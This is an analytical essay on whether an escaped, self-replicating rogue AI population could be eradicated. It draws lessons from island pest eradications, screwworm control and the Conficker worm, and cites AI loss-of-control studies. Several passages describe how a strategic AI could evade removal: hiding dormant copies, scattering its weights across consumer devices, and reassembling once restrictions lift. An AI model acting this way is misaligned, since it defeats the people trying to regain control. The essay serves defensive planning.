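# Mindless replicators and adaptive operators: what past eradications predict about removing a rogue AI population

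## What removal means, and four ways a target can respond to it

A rogue AI population is a set of copies of an AI system that run outside anyone's control and can make more copies of themselves. Nobody has a long record of removing such populations, so people who ask whether removal could work reason from other things that spread. Some of these, such as rats on islands and computer worms, copy themselves without planning. Others are networks of hijacked computers, directed by criminals who rebuild them after each police action. Many island campaigns have removed their targets completely, while the criminal networks have often returned, so it matters which kind of target a rogue AI population would resemble.

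An escape would be a damaging failure that people could recover and learn from if defenders could remove the escaped population, but otherwise the first escape might be permanent. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a response plan on this distinction. He adopts a definition of loss of control under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". He argues that the first kind of case needs a plan for response and recovery. He sees no use in such a plan when regaining control is impossible, and proposes hardening infrastructure in advance so that fewer losses of control are irreversible.

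In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a report for the US policy research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three last resorts against an AI that had already spread around the world: detonating nuclear weapons in space to burn out electronics, shutting down the internet, and using specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue system or crowd it out. He judged none of them reliable and concluded that prevention mattered most. But he considered only global measures that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice, against a system able to threaten human survival or the continuity of government. His conclusion therefore applies much less to a small population found early.

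METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR thought they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) specifies that the agents could not have kept such a deployment running against a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. That finding concerns agents inside a developer, which controls its own machines and can search them. It also may not hold for long, since METR expected robustness to increase substantially within months.

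### Why a takedown is not an eradication

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, whether a rat, a program or an AI system able to copy its own software and weights (the file of numbers that training produces). Much of the disagreement about removing replicators comes from using "removal" for several results. Eradication means removing every member of a population from a stated area, so that it cannot regrow unless someone or something reintroduces it. Suppression means holding the population down by continued effort. A city that poisons its rats every spring suppresses them, and they come back if it stops. An island campaign that kills all but one pregnant female is also only suppression, because her offspring can rebuild the population.

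The difference between the two is easier to miss with computers. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. If it needs no instructions, there is nothing central to seize, and its copies keep spreading even after the machine where it started is unplugged. A botnet is a set of infected computers that take orders from an operator, a person or group who can repair, change or move the botnet. The operator sends the orders from command servers. A takedown cuts the operator off, usually by seizing those servers or the domain names that lead to them.

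Suppose police seize all three command servers of a botnet of 100,000 machines. The operator can no longer send orders through them, but the machines still carry his program. If the program is set to try a fourth address, and he controls it, he can regain the botnet within days. Even if he loses every address, he may still have his skills, his customers and a copy of the code, and can infect new machines. Police seized the servers of Emotet, a large criminal botnet, in January 2021, and its operators returned within a year.

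Defenders often redirect the old addresses to a sinkhole, a server they control that receives the traffic infected machines send to their former operator. The sinkhole keeps the operator out and lets defenders count the machines that contact it, all of which are still infected. Machines infected with Conficker, a worm from 2008, were still contacting sinkholes years after defenders had blocked its creators' access.

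Plans for removing a rogue AI have the same gap. Vermeer considered halting the internet by interfering with the protocol that routes traffic between networks, or by switching off the servers at the root of the domain name system. If everything went well, he wrote, the routing measure would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI, and people would then have to coordinate the eradication without the internet. Disabling the domain name system might not even contain it, since a capable system could use stored numerical addresses. The most direct attack on hardware among his three options, an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear detonations, could also leave parts of the AI intact. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse considerably, the AI might restore itself from backups, and covering a tenth of the Earth's land at high strength would take about 150 detonations.

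Gruetzemacher formally separates the two results. Containment stops the incident by denying the AI the things it runs on, such as data centres, networks and power. Threat neutralization, his term for eliminating the AI itself, has to come before anyone lifts the containment, because otherwise the situation returns to what it was before. He mentions one sure alternative, leaving the restrictions in place indefinitely, which this report calls suppression and which means living without the networks.

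A copy of an AI's weights on an idle disk does nothing, so it is unclear whether it counts as a surviving member of the population. Under the definition of eradication, the population survives if a program left behind by the AI can load the file. If the file can run again only when a person loads it, the population is gone, and that person would be reintroducing it.

### Which past cases count

Anyone who estimates odds from past cases must first choose which cases to include, and that choice can determine the answer. An insurer who wants a sixty-year-old's chance of living another ten years gets one figure from all sixty-year-olds, a lower one from those who smoke and a higher one from those who run marathons. A sixty-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to all three groups. Statisticians call the difficulty of deciding which group to use the reference-class problem. More data does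 not solve it, because the data for each group may already be good.

A rogue AI population replicates, like rats or a computer worm, and it runs on other people's machines, like a worm or a botnet. If it can plan, it also resembles the botnet's operator. These similarities are all real, but listing more of them is less useful than identifying which features of the past cases produced their outcomes. Island campaigns succeed when every animal comes within reach of something that will kill it. Botnets return when a person beyond the defenders' reach notices what went wrong and fixes it. Both outcomes depend more on how the target responds to removal than on whether it is an animal or software, so its response is a more useful basis for sorting the cases.

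### No response, evolved, learned, strategic

Some targets do not respond at all. A worm that its author has abandoned does not change, so a repair that closes the flaw it exploits on one machine will close it on the next. Removal may still slow down, because owners who maintain their computers clean them early, and the remaining machines belong to people who never will. In the defender's records this slowdown can look like adaptation, so anyone who claims that a target adapts has to rule out differences among owners as the cause.

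An evolved response needs no intelligence either. If members of a population differ in heritable ways that affect their survival, removal changes which traits are common. Rats that tolerate a poison leave more young than rats that do not, and after enough generations the poison stops working, although no single rat has changed. Because this response takes generations and depends on variants that already exist or arise by chance, a defender can beat it by switching methods or by finishing before the resistant strain spreads.

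Learning happens within one lifetime. A rat that eats a little bait, falls ill and recovers may refuse that bait afterwards. The rat has to survive the bad experience to learn from it, so the standard remedy is to make the first encounter fatal. In most animals, much of what an individual learns is also lost when it dies. But one copy of an AI system could in principle send what it had learned to all the others, and the remedy would then fail as soon as a single copy survived long enough to do so.

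A strategic target predicts what the defender will do and can act on that prediction before the first removal attempt. For example, a botnet operator might register spare domain names before any police force has heard of him, to prepare for a takedown that may never come. A defender therefore cannot count on a first attempt surprising a strategic target, as it would a rat.

One target can combine these kinds. A botnet usually consists of fairly fixed programs controlled by a strategic operator. Cutting off the operator is worth doing even when it cleans no machines, because the programs then behave like a worm without an author for as long as the operator stays cut off. A rogue AI population whose copies can each plan could not be cut off from its operator in this way, because every copy would be its own operator.

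### Games against nature and games against an opponent

A farmer deciding when to plant is playing what decision theorists call a game against nature. The odds of frost stay the same whatever he decides, even if he announces his plans, so his best course is to estimate those odds and choose the date with the best expected harvest. In a game against an opponent, the odds depend on what the player chooses, or on what the opponent believes the player will choose.

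Fixed targets, like frost, do not react to forecasts. Evolving and learning targets don't either, but their condition depends on what the defender has already done, so the odds of removing them drift. A biologist can measure that drift and include it in the forecast. A rat does not refuse bait because the defender plans to order more next month. A strategic target, by contrast, can react to the forecast itself.

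The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and its outside reviewers argued over this distinction in the 2000s. In 2006 DHS produced a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents by the danger of a deliberate release. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reviewed the model and found fundamental problems, including its treatment of terrorist behaviour. One chapter of the review, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, explains how the model worked. DHS had taken the method, probabilistic risk assessment, from studies of nuclear reactor accidents. The model divided an attack into 17 stages, from how often terrorists would try, through the choice of target and agent, to production, transport and release. It drew the outcome of each stage at random, using odds that came from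 experts. It treated a terrorist's choice among eight types of target the same way as the chance that the authorities would intercept a shipment, or as an engineer treats the chance that a valve will stick.

In a January 2008 draft, which DHS (2008) quotes in its reply, the reviewers objected that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". They wanted models in which terrorists observe US defences and pursue their own goals. They also advised against using the 2006 results for decisions until DHS had corrected the faults.

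DHS gave three useful answers. First, the intelligence analysts who supplied the odds had already considered what terrorists want and know, so the odds accounted for the adversary's intelligence. Second, specialists whom the department polled disagreed, and some thought that an analysis without the reactor method would have serious gaps. Third, the models the reviewers preferred assumed an attacker who knows which choices will do the most damage, which the US government could not always predict even after a decade of sophisticated modelling. DHS argued that this assumption turns risk analysis into planning for the worst case.

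Brown and Cox (2011) sided with the reviewers in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Gerald Brown had sat on the review committee, and Barry Ezell, the lead author of the article they criticized, had co-written a technical note for the DHS reply. In Brown and Cox's simplest example, a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker knows the ranking. He avoids the top two, which he expects the defender to guard, and the bottom two, which probably would not work, and carries out the middle one. The ranking is then wrong because he used it to choose. If he had been unsure of his own judgement and picked the top-ranked attack, the ranking would have been right only because he followed it, and a random ranking would have been right for the same reason.

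A second example works even if the defender keeps the analysis secret. An attacker can try one of two plans, and both sides give plan A a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. Without any defence, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the toll of either to 200,000. Conventional analysis predicts B, so the defender guards against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, he switches to A the 40% of the time that it wouldn't. Guarding against B alone then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 576,000.

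With the same figures, if the attacker can investigate both plans, expected deaths are 342,000 with all the defences on B and 144,000 with the split. If he can investigate neither, concentrating on B is better, with 60,000 expected deaths against 120,000. Brown and Cox advise a defender who does not know which attacker he faces to pick the option whose worst case is least bad. Here that is the split, because its worst case is 144,000 expected deaths rather than 342,000, though it adds 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker can investigate neither plan.

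Their last example, which uses hypothetical numbers, is the most awkward for anyone who wants to learn from past removals. In a defender's records of 2,111 attacks, type A attacks seem to succeed four times as often as type B attacks. The attacker also knows which attacks elite teams carried out and which ordinary teams did.

| Who attacked | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
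| Elite teams | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary teams | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All, as the defender sees them | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both kinds of team are about twice as likely to succeed with B. A looks dangerous only because the elite teams have mostly been doing A. If the defender strengthens the defences against A, the elite teams will move to B and the attacks will get worse. A log of past removals could mislead defenders in the same way. Clearing rented servers might appear to work far more often than clearing home computers only because the operator had put the copies he could spare on the rented servers.

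These constructed cases show that the reactor method can fail against a planner, but not how often it does. The DHS point about all-knowing attackers is also a fair warning for the AI question, where it is easy to assume that the target has perfect foresight and so rule out removal from the start. The main argument still holds, because the attacker in the table needs no special foresight, only one piece of knowledge that the defender lacks. Brown and Cox, replying to Ezell, added that when the attacker has such knowledge, asking analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless". This answers the claim that the numbers already accounted for the adversary's intelligence.

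Unlike an earthquake, an opponent who thinks can also be deterred. In the case where the attacker can investigate both plans, there is a 28% chance that he finds neither would work and attacks nobody. Brown and Cox conclude that a defender can gain by letting an attacker see that an attack would fail.

Gruetzemacher applies the distinction to AI incidents. When people lose control by accident, for instance because many AI systems interact faster than people can follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash, because the problem ends once the systems stop reacting to each other. When an AI is working against its overseers, he recommends deliberate steps of rising severity, each of which stays in force until someone verifies that the threat is gone. If a circuit breaker reset on a schedule, such an AI could simply wait for the reset.

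### How much removal is enough

Whatever the target's response, defenders face one piece of arithmetic. Let a population grow by a share *r* in each period, and let defenders then remove a share *k* of all its members, the removal rate. A population of *N* becomes

*N* × (1 + *r*) × (1 − *k*).

The population shrinks only if (1 + *r*)(1 − *k*) is less than 1, which means *k* must be greater than *r*/(1 + *r*). A population that grows by 10% a period shrinks if defenders remove more than about 9% of it each time. The threshold is a third for a population that grows by half, half for one that doubles, and 90% for one that grows tenfold.

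*k* is a share of all copies, including those nobody has found. If a population doubles every period and defenders can reach only 40% of it, it will grow even if they destroy every copy they can reach. Removal is also slow when *k* is only just above the threshold. With *r* at 0.5, a removal rate of 0.35 would take 364 periods to bring 10,000 copies below one, whereas a rate of 0.9 would take five.

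An example with invented numbers shows how the target's response changes these sums. The population starts at 10,000 copies, *r* is 0.5, and defenders remove half of the copies they face in each period. If the target does not respond, the population falls by a quarter each period and drops below one copy in period 33.

Now suppose the target learns, so that each period's removal rate is 2% lower than the one before: 50%, then 49%, then 48.02%. The decline is small enough that a defender could mistake it for noise. After 21 periods the removal rate falls below the threshold of one third, with about 670 copies left. The population then grows again and passes 10,000 in period 47.

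In the remaining case, the target does not learn, but 5% of the copies are dormant and hidden. Defenders remove the 9,500 active copies by period 32, find no more and stop. The 500 dormant copies then become active, grow unopposed and pass 10,000 within eight periods.

| After period | No response | Removal rate falls 2% a period | 5% dormant and unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
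| 10 | 563 | 1,262 | 1,035 |
| 20 | 32 | 672 | 530 |
| 32 | 1 | 1,213 | 500 (defenders count zero and stop) |
| 40 | 0 | 3,302 | 12,814 |

At period 20 all three campaigns look like successes, because the defenders have removed more than 90% of the copies in each. They could not tell from the total alone which campaign they were in. They could detect the learning target only from the trend in the removal rate, and they could not detect the dormant one at all.

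The two failures have different remedies. Faster removal works against slow learning. If the removal rate starts at 70% and decays in the same way, the learning population is gone in 19 periods, before the decay has much effect. Faster removal doesn't help against dormant copies, because the defenders' mistake there was to stop. If they had kept removing half of the copies each period after the 500 woke, they would have eliminated the population in another 22 periods. But they would have had to keep the removal effort running while their count was zero, for as long as the copies chose to stay dormant.

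A strategic target could arrange for that. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its weights across many consumer devices before containment begins and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the authorities are reported to be lifting their restrictions, the program reassembles the AI, which now also has information about how its first attempt failed. He concedes that such a scattered system might run very slowly and would first need access to a great many devices.

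## Invasive species: removing targets that breed but do not plan

People have carried rats, cats, goats and pigs to islands all over the world, where the animals have driven many native species to extinction. Conservation managers have tried to remove these invaders for more than a century. An island has a definite edge, and managers usually search it after a campaign, so it is fairly clear whether the whole population has gone.

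### The island record

Spatz, Holmes and colleagues (2022) analysed a worldwide database of these campaigns in *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication*. The database holds 2,166 attempts on 1,266 islands, compiled from 1,298 sources, including more than 800 reports and articles and 260 exchanges with experts. It counts each species on each island as a separate attempt, so a project that clears both rats and cats from one island appears twice. Spatz and colleagues excluded trial runs, attempts with poor data, campaigns against farm animals and campaigns that treated only part of an island. That left 1,550 attempts on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019, nearly all after 1950.

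Of these attempts, 1,081 succeeded and 146 failed, which gives the success rate of 88%. Success meant that managers had declared the species absent from the whole island. After poisoning rodents, they wait up to two years before declaring a result, because a few survivors are very hard to find until they have bred. In another 167 cases, managers removed every animal but the species later came back from somewhere else. Spatz and colleagues leave those cases out of the 88% because the removal had worked. The other 156 attempts were planned, unfinished or unconfirmed.

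Counting the reinvaded islands changes the picture, and it changes it more for some animals than for others.

| Target | Succeeded | Succeeded, then reinvaded | Failed | Success rate, reinvasions left out | Share of all three still clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 545 | 135 | 74 | 88% | 72% |
| Mice | 51 | 7 | 19 | 73% | 66% |
| Cats | 80 | 5 | 12 | 87% | 82% |
| Goats, deer and other hoofed animals, except pigs | 150 | 4 | 13 | 92% | 90% |
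| Stoats, weasels, mink and mongooses | 49 | 7 | 2 | 96% | 84% |
| All species | 1,081 | 167 | 146 | 88% | 78% |

Rats returned to a fifth of the islands that managers had cleared of them, while hoofed animals returned to fewer than 3% of the islands cleared of them. Rats swim and stow away on boats, whereas goats mostly need someone to bring them. Eradication attempts succeed less often against mice than against any other group. A likely reason is that a mouse ranges over a much smaller area than a rat, so it can spend its whole life inside a gap in the bait that every rat would cross.

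Most of the successes were on small islands. The median area was about 10 hectares for rats, 260 for cats and 510 for hoofed animals. Spatz and colleagues give areas by species for successful campaigns only, so their figures don't show how the success rate changes with size. They report that the area treated each year has grown exponentially since the 1960s while the success rate has stayed near 88%. Managers adopted new poisons in the 1970s and 1980s and began spreading bait from the air in the 1990s, which probably made up for the harder targets. The success rate was 82% on inhabited islands, where campaigns need residents' consent and have to cover houses and farms.

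All these rates are probably somewhat too high, because people report failures less often than successes. Spatz and colleagues expect the bias to be small. A hundred unreported failures would lower the 88% rate to 81%.

In *Invasive rodent eradications in French Pacific islands*, Weiss, Brescia and colleagues (2025) compiled 85 attempts on 77 islands between 1982 and 2022. They counted an attempt as successful if a search at least two years later found no rodents. The success rate was 90% in New Caledonia and Wallis, where the islands were smaller than 60 hectares, and 56% in French Polynesia, where they were larger. Nearly all the operations (97%) used the same poison, brodifacoum, so a difference in poison cannot explain much of the gap. But the territories also differ in other ways, including who ran the campaigns, so island size may account for only part of it. Weiss and colleagues also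 found that 76% of the New Caledonian operations had no protocol for preventing reinvasion, so some of those successes may not last.

### Campaigns on mainlands, and against plants and insects

Eradication has succeeded less often against other organisms in less enclosed places. *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (Pluess, Cannon and colleagues, 2012) reviews 136 campaigns against invasive invertebrates, weeds and plant diseases, of which 49% succeeded. It tests four factors that specialists commonly believed to matter: a quick start, a small infestation, prior knowledge of the species and being on an island. Only the size of the infestation made a clear difference. Local campaigns succeeded most often, and national ones succeeded 32% of the time.

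The finding that islands did no better than mainlands need not contradict the island record, because the study classed the whole of New Zealand as an island. A shore helps when it encloses an area that a team can cover completely, which is much harder in a whole country than on 10 hectares of rock.

A second analysis, *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012), supports this reading. It expanded the data to 173 campaigns and used an algorithm to find the factors that best separated successes from failures. In greenhouses, which have walls and an owner with money at stake, 91.7% of campaigns succeeded. When the algorithm began with the factors that managers can influence, it split the campaigns at an infested area of 4,905 hectares (about 49 square kilometres). Campaigns succeeded 66.7% of the time below that size and 32.5%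 above it. Among the larger infestations, 46.6% of campaigns that started within 11 months of detection succeeded, compared with 15.2% of those that started later. The exact cut-off is unreliable, because the algorithm chose it to fit these data and 73 of the campaigns had no recorded area.

Part of the gap between 88% and roughly 50% comes from how the studies treated unfinished campaigns. Both of these analyses counted campaigns still in progress at the end of 2009 as failures, while Spatz and colleagues left unfinished campaigns out. A larger dataset shows the effect of that choice. *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs* (Tobin, Kean and colleagues, 2013) covers 672 programmes against insects and their relatives in 91 countries, and records 395 successes, 110 failures and 167 programmes that were unfinished or had an unknown outcome. The success rate is 78% without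 the unresolved programmes and 59% if they all count as failures.

Insect eradications were also less likely to succeed over larger areas, but the effect was modest. Each tenfold increase in area divided the odds of success by about 1.3, so a programme with an 80% chance of success would have about a 65% chance if the infestation covered a thousand times the area. Each tenfold increase also multiplied costs by about 2.6, and failed programmes cost about as much as successful ones of the same size.

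Whether managers could find the insect mattered far more. The odds of success were 8.1 times higher for species that are easy to detect, generally those for which there is a trap with a scent that attracts only them. Wood-boring insects, which live out of sight under bark, had odds 14.6 times lower than insects that eat leaves or fruit. When Tobin and colleagues excluded the two most frequent targets, the spongy moth and the Mediterranean fruit fly, detectability remained important, but the advantage of one detection method over another disappeared.

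People can also remove mammals from larger land masses. *The large-scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe* covers 15 big programmes and counts 12 as successful. Some, such as those against muskrats and coypu (a large South American rodent), cleared areas with no neighbouring population to refill them. Others, including the removal of grey squirrels from the Welsh island of Anglesey and of mink from parts of the Scottish Highlands, cleared areas that neighbouring populations could refill. Those areas stay clear only while people keep watching for newcomers and removing them.

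### What a successful campaign needs

Three conditions account for most of this pattern. Every animal must come within reach of something that will kill it or stop it breeding, removals must outpace births, by the threshold given earlier, and no new animals must arrive from outside.

A modern campaign against rats on a small island can meet the first two conditions almost at once. Helicopters drop poisoned bait in overlapping strips, so that every rat has some within its usual range, and a second drop follows soon after. Managers try to choose a season when the rats are hungry and few are breeding. If the plan works, nearly all the rats die within weeks, before another generation can replace them. Hunting goats takes years, so hunters have to kill faster than the herd breeds throughout, even at the end, when each goat takes far longer to find.

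The first condition doesn't always have to be met in full, because in some species a very small population dies out by itself, for instance when males and females no longer find each other. Pluess, Cannon and colleagues cite evidence of this from the spongy moth in the United States, where managers may not have to kill the last moths. They add that the effect seems to be weak in many animals, so it isn't something to rely on.

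The third condition depends on geography and on people. Water keeps goats away but not rats, and quarantine rules have to cover whatever water does not stop. When rats turn up on a cleared island, managers can find out whether this condition or the first one failed by comparing the rats' DNA with samples taken before the poisoning. If the DNA matches the old population, some rats survived and the baiting needs to improve, but if it matches rats from a neighbouring island, boats need better inspection.

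### The screwworm's return

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in open wounds, and its larvae eat the living flesh of cattle, wildlife, pets and occasionally people. Nobody can check every wound on every deer, so American entomologists used the fly's mating habits against it. They bred screwworms in factories, sterilised them with radiation and released them from aircraft. A wild female usually mates only once, so one that mates with a sterile male usually has no offspring.

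Edward Knipling, who proposed the method, used simple arithmetic to show why it becomes more effective as the target gets rarer. Suppose 1,000 wild males and 1,000 wild females would produce five times their number in the next generation. If planes release 9,000 sterile males each generation, only one mating in ten is fertile at first, and the wild population halves to 500 of each sex. The next 9,000 sterile males outnumber the wild ones 18 to 1, and the population falls to about 132 of each sex, then 9, then none. Killing 90% of the flies in each generation would instead halve the population every time, leaving about 62 of each sex after four generations.

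With only 3,000 sterile males, one mating in four is fertile and the population grows by a quarter. Repeating the same release in the next generation has even less effect because there are more wild flies. In this example, the population shrinks only if there are more than four sterile males for each wild one, so spreading too few sterile flies over too large an area can fail everywhere.

The method cleared the Caribbean island of Curaçao in the 1950s and the United States in the 1960s. But flies kept arriving from Mexico, so the United States and its neighbours pushed the campaign south until, by the early 2000s, they had reached the narrow eastern end of Panama. There they continually released sterile flies to keep South American flies out. This barrier kept the countries to the north free of the fly until 2023, when it failed and the screwworm moved back up through Central America and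 Mexico.

The New World screwworm reached a calf in South Texas in June 2026. According to Texas Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026), the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reported only four new infestations in August and three in September, and the outbreak seemed to be under control. More than 90 followed in November, spread across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. The entomologist Sonja Swiger said the summer had been too hot and dry for the fly. If she is right, the weather accounted for much of the apparent success of the sterile-fly releases, and the low counts were a poor guide to whether the campaign was working.

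The USDA had counted 130 infested animals by 12 November, up from 79 at the start of the month, according to KEDT's *New World screwworm cases rise to 130* (2026). Of these cases, 67 were still active. All but two were in livestock or pets, possibly because wild animals are inspected less often. Traps had also caught wild screwworms in six places.

Two factories, in Panama and Mexico, together produce about 200 million sterile flies a week. By June, politicians of both parties agreed that the supply was far too small, according to *As New World screwworm reaches Texas* (Birenbaum, 2026). In the autumn the USDA moved some releases from Texas towards Arizona and New Mexico, and inspectors then found more cases in South Texas. The department is building a third factory, in Texas, for an estimated $600 million, and expects it to open in April 2027. Sandra Leyendecker, a regional director at the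 Texas Animal Health Commission, told Texas Public Radio that she hoped for enough flies by late 2027 "if everything goes as planned".

The fly need not have changed for this to happen. It crossed a barrier that people had stopped maintaining well enough and entered territory where they no longer had the capacity to fight it. A removal can therefore be reversed after decades even when the target never adapts to it.

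### Rats that avoid traps and goats that hide

These animals are cautious, they remember, and they evolve over generations, even though they do not plan against their hunters.

James Russell and colleagues described an extreme case in *Intercepting the first rat ashore*, which *Nature* published in 2005. They fitted a radio collar to a male Norway rat and released him on Motuhoropapa, a rat-free New Zealand island of 9.5 hectares. Although they could track him and had traps, bait and trained dogs, they failed to catch him for ten weeks. He then swam 400 metres across open water to another island, where a trap baited with penguin meat caught him 18 weeks after his release.

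This is a single case, and most rats do not need 18 weeks of expert attention, but it is informative because the rat's situation resembles that of the last survivor of a campaign or the first arrival after one. A rat alone on an island has no competitors and plenty of natural food, so bait and traps attract him less than they would in a crowded population. Managers of rat-free islands have responded by keeping several kinds of trap and bait permanently in place and sending dogs quickly when someone reports a rat. They also don't assume that a method that killed most of a population will kill the last survivor.

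Avoiding poison is a more common problem. Wild rats are wary of unfamiliar food and often take only a little, so a fast-acting poison tends to leave survivors that refuse the bait. Brodifacoum works better because it takes several days to cause symptoms. By the time a rat feels ill, it has usually eaten a fatal dose and does not connect the illness with the bait. However, brodifacoum stays in animal tissue for a long time and can kill birds that eat the bait or the dead rats, so managers sometimes have to take native birds into captivity until the danger has passed.

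Goats learn to fear people. Those that survive a helicopter hunt may hide in thick vegetation or caves when they hear another helicopter, and hunters can spend days looking for a single animal. To find them, managers use a "Judas goat", a captured goat that they fit with a radio collar and release. Goats dislike being alone, so it looks for others and leads the hunters to them. The hunters shoot its companions and leave it alive to find more. In the Galápagos, managers improved on this with what Pluess and colleagues call "super-Judas goats", females that vets had sterilised and treated with hormones to keep them attracting males.

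In 2009, Felipe Cruz and colleagues published the costs of one such campaign, on the Galápagos island of Santiago. It removed more than 79,000 goats from about 58,000 hectares over four and a half years, and cost about $6.1 million. The last 1,000 goats cost $2 million to remove, or $2,000 each, compared with about $50 each for the others. The managers then spent almost $500,000 more confirming that none were left. Some of the extra cost per goat would have arisen even if the goats had learned nothing, because a few animals on a large island are hard to find.

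The Judas method relies on goats seeking company, a habit they did not give up. A goat that escapes may become more afraid of helicopters, but there is no sign that any herd worked out that the collared newcomer was leading hunters to it. Managers who understood the habit could therefore keep using it until they had killed all the goats.

### Rats that survive the poison

A population can evolve resistance to a method that its members cannot avoid through caution and memory. Farmers and city authorities began using warfarin, a poison that stops blood from clotting, around 1950. By 1958 rats on a Scottish farm could survive eating it, and resistant rats soon appeared in Wales and elsewhere. Resistance spread faster the more thoroughly people used warfarin. Geneticists later traced it to changes in a single gene.

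Chemists responded with stronger poisons of the same general type, including brodifacoum, which came into use in the 1970s. By then the standard poison had been failing in the affected areas for well over a decade, although farmers could still use traps and older, faster-acting poisons. The replacements were also more dangerous to other wildlife. In 2022, Sran and colleagues reported apparent resistance to brodifacoum in ship rats at a New Zealand site where nobody had used poisons of this type to control rodents. If they are right, some rats can survive the main poison used in island campaigns before a campaign begins.

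Resistance to poison threatens suppression more than eradication, because an island campaign that kills every rat within weeks leaves no survivors to pass resistance on. An eradication can still fail if some rats on the island are already resistant, but managers can test captured rats for resistance before choosing a poison.

The organisms released against a target can evolve too. Screwworm cases in the United States rose to about 95,000 in 1972, after years of low numbers. Guy Bush and colleagues suggested in *Science* in 1976 that the warm, crowded rearing rooms in the fly factories had unintentionally favoured flies that grew well indoors but flew badly outside, so the sterile males lost the competition for wild females. Other specialists blamed the weather, and the cause is still uncertain. The programme began replacing its factory strains with fresh wild stock, a sensible precaution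 under either explanation.

In all these cases, adaptation or wariness made removal slower or more expensive, but rarely impossible. The extra time and money went mostly to removing the last animals or to campaigns that lasted for years. Managers had time to find out why a method was failing, because a rat's fear of new food or a goat's need for company changes little from year to year. Warfarin resistance is the clearest exception, since it spread faster than chemists could produce a good replacement. But even resistant rats did not change again in response to being studied, and what managers learned from one population usually applied to the next.

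## Computer worms with and without a live author

Conficker is a worm that infected millions of Windows computers, starting in November 2008. Its authors attended to it for less than five months and then stopped. The program and the machines stayed much the same, so comparing the two periods shows what an author adds to a population that can already copy itself. Nobody has publicly identified the authors, who may have been one person.

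### The authors against the Working Group

The worm entered through a flaw in Windows that let a message from a stranger run a program on the computer. Microsoft had released a fix on 23 October 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared, but the security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked it in January. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security and based on interviews with 15 of the defenders, describes how fast the worm spread. On 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour were probing one research institute's monitoring network, and by nine the next morning there were 115,000 an hour.

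Every machine infected with Conficker used the date to generate a list of 250 domain names, which it tried to contact every three hours. The worm's authors could compute the same list in advance. They had to register only one of the names and host a file there to send out orders or a new version, whereas the defenders had to block all 250 every day. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran explain in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* that the machines ran a file only if it carried a digital signature, which required a private key that the worm's authors kept. Researchers who registered a name could therefore count the machines that contacted it but could not give them orders.

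The second version, B, appeared on 29 December. It also spread on USB drives and by trying more than 240 common passwords, and it switched off antivirus programs. The need to download a file of geographical data from a public website had slowed version A. After the file moved, the worm's authors packed a copy inside B.

At first the defence was improvised, with researchers registering domain names by hand. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes one company, Support Intelligence, registering 500 a day at its own expense. On 3 February 2009 researchers, the FBI and the companies that run .com and other domain endings met in Atlanta with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names. ICANN waived its fees and the companies began blocking names in bulk. Microsoft announced the alliance, which called itself the Conficker Working Group, on 12 February and offered $250,000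 for information leading to an arrest. By then the group had registered every name on the worm's lists for the next ten days.

The worm's authors responded within days. A modified version of B let infected machines receive updates without contacting any domain, and a much larger revision, C, followed in early March. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *Conficker C Analysis*, estimated that C left as little as 15% of B's code untouched. C generated 50,000 domain names a day instead of 250, across 110 domain endings instead of eight, and most of the new endings belonged to countries with their own rules. It also let infected machines find each other and pass signed updates directly.

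| Version | First seen | Names produced per day | Domain endings | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20–21 November 2008 | 250 | 5 | |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | 8 | Spreads by USB drive and guessed passwords; carries its own geographical data |
| B++ | Mid-February 2009 | 250 | 8 | Accepts updates without contacting a domain |
| C | Early March 2009 | 50,000 | 110 | Infected machines pass updates to each other |
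| E | 7 April 2009 | None | None | Delivers spam software and fake antivirus software, then deletes itself |

(These are the Working Group's labels. Microsoft called the last three C, D and E.)

Conficker's authors were following cryptography research as well as the Working Group. Version B used MD6, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, only weeks after a team led by the cryptographer Ron Rivest published it. Rivest's team quietly corrected a programming error in its MD6 code in January, and Porras and colleagues found the identical correction in version C.

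Nearly a million machines upgraded to C, some on 5 March and more on 10 and 17 March, when the defenders mistakenly failed to register a name on that day's list. On 1 April, C would start using a longer list of 50,000 names a day. Symantec, an antivirus company, thought registering that many every day was practically infeasible, and the Working Group had less than three weeks to try. ICANN had to reach the operators of more than 100 country endings. Some wanted court orders first, and one took the request as a threat, but the great majority cooperated, and 1 April passed without an update.

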